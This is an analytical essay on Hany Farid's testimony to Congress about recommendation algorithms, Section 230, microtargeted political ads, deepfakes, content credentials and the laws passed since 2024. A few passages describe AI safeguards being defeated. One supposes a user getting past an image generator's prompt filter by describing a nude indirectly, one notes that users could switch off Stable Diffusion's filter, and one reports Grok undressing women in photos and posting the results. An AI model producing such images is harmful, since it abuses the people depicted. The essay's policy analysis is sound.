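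Farid's broader claim about engagement has held up better, at least on Twitter, now X. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose with those users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured angry posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered X users' feeds for ten days before the 2024 election. Users who saw less partisan hostility felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. In 2026 Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported that switching users from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic one moved some of their opinions to the right, while switching others the opposite way had no comparable effect. Ranking can influence people, but the evidence that YouTube leads ordinary viewers into extremism is weak.

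### What Farid proposed

Farid's first recommendation was that platforms rank trusted information above untrusted information and respectful posts above hateful ones. He told Representative Brett Guthrie that a company could do this even without software that reliably detects falsehoods. He also wanted people or software to check a post once it began to go viral, since most posts get nearly all their attention within hours.

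Ranking avoids some disputes over removal, but someone must still decide which sources deserve trust. Several Republicans doubted that the companies would decide fairly. Representative Greg Gianforte described an advertisement by a Montana elk foundation in which a woman recalled hunting with her father. Google had rejected it over concerns about animal cruelty, then reversed the decision after Gianforte's office intervened. Representative Richard Hudson complained of liberal bias, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote that the answer to bad speech was more speech. Farid told Representative Latta that nobody had produced compelling evidence of consistent political bias. He repeated his 2019 call for clear and consistent rules, which would help test the complaint of bias.

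Farid expected advertisers to bring the fastest change, saying that ten chief executives could force it by withdrawing their money. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook, yet its revenue for that quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier. Facebook had millions of smaller advertisers, so the largest had less power over it than he assumed.

Farid also wanted changes to the law and more competition, which he hoped would lead a rival to find a better business model. In his written answers, he called for "modest changes" to Section 230 that would make companies responsible for harm when their services are "poorly designed or managed". He did not define those words or propose any text. Representative Greg Walden asked him whether platforms should face more accountability for content they amplify to keep their legal protection. Farid talked about transparency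 and business incentives but did not answer the question.

Neil Fried, a former chief counsel to the committee, had a more developed proposal, close to the reasonable-moderation condition from the 2019 hearing. In the official transcript, he argues that a website should be liable for ignoring illegal activity, just as a nightclub can be for ignoring drug dealing on its premises. But his proposal covered only illegal activity, and he warned that speech needed more care. It would therefore do little about a lawful conspiracy video that YouTube recommended.

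Farid pointed to Germany as proof that strict rules work. He said its 2017 law on illegal posts carried penalties of up to 50 million euros "for each failure" and had led companies to hire more and better moderators. But the largest fines were for systemic failures in handling complaints, not individual mistakes. The law also covered only posts that were already criminal in Germany, so it is a poor model for regulating disinformation that US law permits.

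Some members wanted to move slowly. Representative Adam Kinzinger had taken no position on Section 230 and preferred to try narrower laws first, including his own bills on fake accounts. Representative Buddy Carter feared that federal rules would suppress innovation. Farid agreed with Kinzinger that Congress should not rush.

### Microtargeted political advertising

Microtargeting means using personal data to show an advertisement only to a narrow group. Spencer Overton, a law professor and president of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, explained how Russian operatives used it in 2016. They ran accounts that appeared to belong to Black Americans, built trust, and then urged followers to protest by not voting. Black people made up 13 percent of the population, but over 38 percent of the Facebook advertisements the Russians bought were aimed at Black audiences. Overton argued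 that Section 230 should not protect a platform whose own tools help an advertiser discriminate.

Representative Anna Eshoo's H.R. 7014 would have banned microtargeting for political advertisements. In his written answers, Farid supported it as the right balance between protecting political speech and preventing manipulation. He expected critics to object that small campaigns could not afford to advertise to everyone, and suggested changing prices to give every campaign equal and affordable access. This would have required another rule on what platforms may charge. The bill never became law. Since October 2025, the European Union has required explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target political advertisements online. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising there.

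### What the courts have done

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Islamic State gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her family argued that YouTube had aided the group by recommending its videos. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Court held that platforms do not aid terrorism merely by running recommendation software that treats all content alike, so the family's claim would probably have failed whether or not Section 230 applied.

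*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that the First Amendment protects a platform when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. It did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A feed that ranks trusted sources higher, as Farid proposed, looks like protected expression, so Congress would struggle to require one. The engagement-driven feed he criticized may have less protection.

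A federal appeals court in Philadelphia soon relied on *Moody* to rule against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A ten-year-old girl had died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" after TikTok recommended a video of it. The court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, Section 230 does not cover it, because the law protects platforms only for information that others provide. Other courts have disagreed. In February 2025 a federal appeals court in Virginia held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. That July a New York appeals court voted three to two to reject similar claims over the 2022 Buffalo shooting. It added that the plaintiffs would lose even if the recommendations were the platforms' own speech, because the First Amendment would then protect the recommendations.

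Plaintiffs have done better by challenging features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, which fit Farid's phrase "poorly designed" more closely. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Both companies said they would appeal. The same week a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. In the Los Angeles case, the judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for what other people had posted, so the verdict offers little help to someone harmed by a false claim that a platform recommended.

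## September 2019 and November 2024: what to do about deepfakes

In September 2019 Farid told a House subcommittee that nobody could yet detect deepfakes quickly and accurately enough to cover the whole internet, and he made four fairly general requests. By November 2024 deepfakes had become much cheaper to make and more convincing, and he gave senators 16 recommendations for recipients ranging from computer science departments to Visa.

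### Signing genuine recordings

At the 2019 hearing, members watched a video in which Representative Michael Waltz, a former Green Beret, appeared to cheer for the Navy's football team against the Army's. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Albany, had made it by combining a one-minute YouTube clip of Waltz with the expressions and voice from a recording of Representative Don Beyer. Lyu told the House Science Committee that the work took about eight hours on a $3,000 computer.

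Farid divided defences against deepfakes into reactive and proactive. Reactive tools look for traces of manipulation after a file appears online. They need no special camera, but he said none could handle billions of uploads a day. He saw more promise in a proactive method that Truepic sold, which he called control capture in his written statement to the House Science Committee.

A camera app computes a digital signature of a photograph or video as the user records it. The app then cryptographically signs that signature and stores it on a secure server or a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. Anyone who later finds a copy can check it against the stored signature. Farid told Beyer that the blockchain was optional, since a trusted server would also work.

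Signing recordings at capture identifies genuine ones, so this method doesn't need to keep up with each new way of faking them. But Farid acknowledged that people would have to use special camera software and that platforms would have to read the signatures. A valid signature also proves only that nobody has changed the file since its capture. A camera can correctly sign a picture of a staged event or of a screen showing a deepfake.

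### The four requests of 2019

Farid wanted funders to spend at least as much on detecting fakes as on the research that made them possible. The committee had approved a bill on detection research the day before he testified, and a version became law in December 2020. The law directed two federal science agencies to support such research but did not require equal funding. Lyu also wanted more money for detection, though he expected forgers to keep adapting to each new detector.

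He also asked researchers to put safeguards on technology that others could misuse. He said they could publish their findings without posting the code and data, and build watermarks into their software's output.

The other two requests were for platforms to enforce their own rules and for schools and public campaigns to teach people how to judge information. Farid criticized Facebook for leaving up a video of Speaker Nancy Pelosi that had been altered without AI, by slowing down real footage. Camille François of Graphika, a company that analyzes online networks, told the committee that the most sophisticated propagandists tended to use authentic material. Even a perfect deepfake detector would therefore miss much of the problem.

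Representative Sherrill asked Farid to rate, from 1 to 10, the chance of a convincing deepfake of a candidate in the 2020 elections. He chose 5, because "the cheap stuff still works." He thought it more likely that someone would first dismiss a real video as a deepfake.

### The harms he described in 2024

In 2019 Farid said that putting someone's face into a video took hundreds of pictures. In his 2024 statement to the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote that a single photograph was enough to put a person into non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). He cited a survey of 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent said they had been victims and 1.8 percent said they had created such images.

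The figures match a 2024 study by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, which asked specifically about deepfake pornography. Farid presented them as figures for NCII in general, so he understated how directly they supported his point. He also called them "surely a lower bound", because many victims don't know they are victims and many perpetrators won't admit what they did. That is plausible, but when so few people answer yes, a few careless responses can also inflate the figures.

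AI-generated CSAM was a small but growing part of the reports to NCMEC, which received more than 10,000 such reports over two years, according to a letter in the hearing record. NCMEC counted over a million AI-related reports in 2025, but most came from Amazon, which had found abuse images in data it had gathered to train AI. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much material people are generating.

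Farid relied on individual cases when he discussed fraud. A finance worker in Hong Kong paid out $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. A mother heard what sounded like her kidnapped daughter and a demand for $50,000, then learned that the girl was safe at home. These cases show that such fraud is possible, but not how common it is. Senator Marsha Blackburn cited $10 billion in annual losses to scams, but nobody at the hearing could say how much of that involved AI. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports gave more useful evidence about scale, citing research in which AI cut the cost of a personalized phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents.

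Farid's figures on disinformation are the weakest part of his case. He noted that 28 percent of Americans had believed in 2020 that Bill Gates planned to use vaccines to implant tracking microchips, and that 17 percent believed in QAnon. Farid expected fabricated images to make such campaigns worse, but neither belief depended on deepfakes, so the polls are mainly evidence of how well disinformation campaigns work without them.

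He thought the most pernicious effect might be the "liar's dividend", a term from Citron and another law professor, Robert Chesney, for the advantage a liar gains when people know that any recording could be fake. When a family sued Tesla over a fatal crash, the company's lawyers suggested that a recording of Elon Musk praising the cars' self-driving might be a deepfake, but the judge rejected the argument. In experiments published in 2024 with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could gain support by calling a written report of a scandal fake, but that the tactic did little against video. That may change as people get more used to convincing fake videos.

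### What people and software can detect

Farid told senators that he was good at spotting fakes but was finding it "really hard". His statement cites two kinds of experiment without naming them, and both appear to be his own.

In their 2022 study of faces, Sophie Nightingale and Farid showed 315 people a mixture of real and AI-generated faces. The participants classified 48 percent correctly, about what guessing would achieve. Another 219 people, who received training and feedback, reached 59 percent. The generator in that study is now old, so people would probably do no better with today's generators.

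In the voice study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid, participants who heard a real voice and an AI clone of it judged them to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. In a separate task, they identified an AI voice as AI only about 60 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure measures how closely the clones resembled the speakers, not how many people believed a clone was genuine. The participants didn't know the speakers. A parent might do better, or worse in a panic.

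Farid opposed teaching people to look for mistakes such as extra fingers, because the next generation of software would fix them. He did not think people could rely on automatic detection instead. Suppose that one phone call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice and that a detector is right 95 percent of the time, the top of the range Farid gave. In 100,000 calls it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes, but it would also flag 4,995 genuine calls, so about 98 percent of its warnings would be wrong. The same detector could still help an investigator who already had reason to suspect a particular recording.

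When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about phone scams, Farid added that phone lines degrade the sound and that monitoring everyone's calls would raise serious privacy concerns. He wanted to put the burden on the companies that sell voice cloning.

### The sixteen recommendations

Farid arranged his proposals by the stages through which a deepfake passes.

| Stage | What Farid recommended |
|---|---|
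| Research | Peer reviewers should consider safety and ethics; researchers should weigh the risks of releasing code openly; mathematics and engineering students should study more ethics and humanities |
| Creation | AI services should attach content credentials, check prompts and outputs, and verify who their customers are |
| Distribution | Platforms should moderate better and share a database of NCII; advertisers should refuse to appear beside harmful material; payment firms should drop services that mainly produce or host it; hosting and network companies should be more careful about whom they serve |
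| Consumption | Families should agree on a code word for emergency calls; schools should teach students to check information; victims of NCII can turn to support organisations |
| Legislation | Congress should pass national rules and coordinate with allies; reform Section 230; give police more resources for CSAM and NCII cases |

His main example for the research stage was pix2pix, software from his own university that could, for instance, turn a daytime photograph into a night scene. Someone used it to build DeepNude, which produced fake nudes from pictures of clothed women. Farid wrote that this happened "shortly after its release" and that the creators should have foreseen it. But DeepNude appeared in 2019, more than two years after pix2pix, which was released before the word "deepfake" existed. The case shows how hard it is to predict the uses of a general method. His narrower request,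 that researchers think about risks before publishing code, is easier to defend. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impacts of their work.

### How content credentials work

The most technically detailed recommendation concerns content credentials, which follow a standard from an industry coalition, the C2PA. If OpenAI's software generates a picture, for example, it attaches a record stating that AI made the picture, computes a cryptographic hash of the image, and signs both with a secret key. A viewer's software can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the image or the record. A certificate confirms that the key belongs to OpenAI. Mounir Ibrahim told the Senate Commerce Committee that his company, Truepic, provided the authority behind that certificate.

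But anyone can delete the record. A screenshot does not include it, and many platforms strip such data from uploads. Farid therefore also wanted a watermark, an invisible pattern in the picture itself that can survive some editing, and a fingerprint that the AI company computes from the picture and keeps on its own server. The fingerprint resembles a PhotoDNA signature, so a platform that receives a stripped copy can look up the fingerprint and restore the record. Farid told Senator Hickenlooper that the three measures work well together but are "not bulletproof".

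Farid claimed that only this kind of technology works at the scale of the internet. It takes little computation, so it can run at that scale, but its adoption has been much more limited. Ibrahim said that LinkedIn, Meta, YouTube and TikTok had begun using the standard to varying degrees, while Farid wrote to Senator Schatz that many of the largest platforms were "noticeably absent". In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with content credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description they had to open.

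Farid told Senator Ben Ray Luján that the standard works for sound as well as images. Ibrahim agreed but warned, as Farid did not, that someone could play a fake voice through a speaker and record it with a device that signs the recording as genuine. Software can often recognise a photograph of a screen, but Ibrahim said it could not reliably detect the same trick with sound.

### Following one image

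Suppose a man wants a fake nude picture of a colleague and has one photograph from her LinkedIn profile. If he asks a well-run commercial service, a language model checks his prompt and should reject it. If he gets past it by describing the picture indirectly, a second model checks the finished image and may block it. These checks will miss some abusive images and block some legitimate art or medical pictures.

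If the picture gets through, the service's identity records could lead the police to the user who made it. The content credentials would help much less. They show viewers that AI made the picture, but the person depicted may be humiliated even if everyone knows it is fake. Labelling therefore works better against deception than against sexual abuse.

These safeguards also depend on the company wanting them. In the winter of 2025–26, users of X got Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to undress women in photographs and post the results publicly. X restricted the feature only after an international outcry.

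The man could instead download an openly released model and run it on his own computer. Nobody would check his prompt or identity, and he could remove any watermarking code. Farid wrote that Stability AI had released its image generator Stable Diffusion with "no guardrails". The generator did have a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off, so the practical difference was small. When Schatz asked how to label the output of open models, Farid answered that he knew of no obvious solution that would be hard to circumvent. This is the largest gap in his plan, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

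Next, the man posts the picture on a social network. Software may detect nudity, but it cannot determine whether the woman consented. Once she reports the picture and the platform confirms that it is NCII, the platform can add its hash to the shared database, and other members can use hash matching to block new uploads. One such database, StopNCII.org, already existed, although Farid wrote as if companies still had to create it. Microsoft's letter in the hearing record describes how the company was using StopNCII.org to keep such images out of Bing's search results.

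A database like this needs a copy of the image to start from. Dorota Mani told senators that her family had never seen the pictures classmates made of her daughter, so they had nothing to hash. Hash matching on a company's servers would also miss a picture in an end-to-end encrypted group chat, and a website devoted to such images would not join the scheme.

Payment firms might be able to put pressure on that website by refusing to process its payments. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub in December 2020, and the site removed millions of videos uploaded by unverified users. Farid cited this case and Backpage, a classified advertising site that card companies dropped in 2015 over sex trafficking. A site funded by advertising or cryptocurrency is less vulnerable to this pressure.

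If the picture still circulates, the advice for consumers offers the woman little protection. Her colleagues probably can't tell it is fake, and a code word only helps with phone calls, so she would have to rely on the law.

### Free speech, anonymity and privacy

The payment proposal carries a risk that Farid did not discuss. The card companies dropped Backpage after a county sheriff demanded it, and a federal appeals court held later that year that his campaign violated the First Amendment. Payment firms can also go too far on their own. In 2025 the game stores Steam and itch.io removed or hid many adult games, including lawful ones, after pressure from payment companies. Farid's wording covers businesses that "primarily" deal in illegal "and harmful" content, and harmful content is a much broader category than illegal content.

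Requiring customers to identify themselves has a similar drawback. Farid compared it to the checks that banks make and said it would warn creators that they are not anonymous. But unlike a bank customer, someone using an image generator may be making political satire under a government he fears. The company would also hold identity documents that thieves want. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained about 70,000 users' ID photos from a contractor. Services that specialise in realistic images of real people have a stronger reason to check identities than general image generators do.

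To draw that line, Brookman suggested that a tool people use mostly for harm should carry heavier duties than a general one such as ChatGPT. He also thought a voice-cloning company could at least make the speaker read a script to prove consent. Farid proposed a more general test in his answers to Senator Cantwell, that AI companies should be held responsible for harms they "knew or should have known" would come from their products. Brookman's version gives companies a clearer idea of what to do.

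The two also disagreed about privacy law. Blackburn asked whether a federal privacy standard would help, and Farid said it was too late for people already online, because a forger needs so little material. Asked a similar question, Brookman said that scammers also buy information about relatives and whereabouts to make their stories believable. Brookman has the better argument on fraud, though Farid is right that such a law would do little to stop someone from copying a face or voice.

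Farid was more cautious about political deepfakes, because it is not illegal for a politician to lie. He expected opponents to challenge new election laws in California and Minnesota on First Amendment grounds. By the time he testified, a federal judge had blocked most of one California law, and the judge struck it down in August 2025.

### Legislation since 2024

Congress acted fastest on NCII. Mani told senators about another family who had spent eight months asking Snapchat to remove deepfakes of their daughter. Snapchat removed them within 24 hours of a call from Senator Ted Cruz. Cruz and Klobuchar's Take It Down Act, the 2025 law with the 48-hour removal rule, also makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic fakes. Offenders face up to two years in prison when the victim is an adult and up to three when the victim is a child.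 The removal rule, which took effect in May 2026, also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

In the example above, the woman could now demand removal and the man could face prosecution even if he had used an open model. But the law punishes publishing the picture or threatening to publish it, so it would not apply if he kept the picture to himself. Critics also fear false complaints, because a platform risks a federal penalty for leaving up an unlawful picture but faces no liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. In November 2024, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, to which Farid referred victims, had urged Congress to pass the bill. By the following spring it still supported the criminal provisions but warned that people would abuse the removal system.

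The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who knowingly make or share sexual deepfakes of them, for fixed damages of $150,000 or more. A 2022 law already lets victims sue over real images. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026, during the outcry over Grok, but it has stalled in the House.

The broader NO FAKES Act would give everyone a right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised copies after a complaint. They could not use Section 230 as a defence, because the bill counts as an intellectual property law for the purposes of that section. The bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026 but has not become law.

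Regulators have been less consistent about the toolmakers. Brookman praised the Federal Trade Commission's 2024 case against Rytr, whose software could generate endless fake product reviews. In December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, set aside its order against the company, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in early 2025 and found that four had no meaningful way to confirm the speaker's consent.

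### Does Section 230 cover what AI produces?

Farid wanted Congress to amend Section 230 so that companies would face enough liability to make them practise "safety by design", which means preventing foreseeable harm before releasing a product. The existing law protects a platform that hosts a user's deepfake much more clearly than it protects the company whose AI made it.

Whether Section 230 protects an AI company depends on whether the company is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the image. The company can argue that the user supplied the photograph and the request, and that its software is a neutral tool like a word processor. The opposing argument, which seems stronger, at least for images, is that the user typed a sentence and the model produced every pixel. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the *Gonzalez v. Google* hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall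 outside the law. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that they did not intend it to protect such content.

Courts have said little so far about whether Section 230 covers generative AI. When a mother sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, the company argued mainly that its chatbot's words were protected speech, and it settled in January 2026 without a ruling on Section 230. A 2023 bill to exclude generative AI from the law never passed. If courts exclude it, victims could sue companies such as xAI, which makes Grok, without waiting for the reform Farid requested. But someone harmed by a deepfake made at home with an open model might still have no company to sue.
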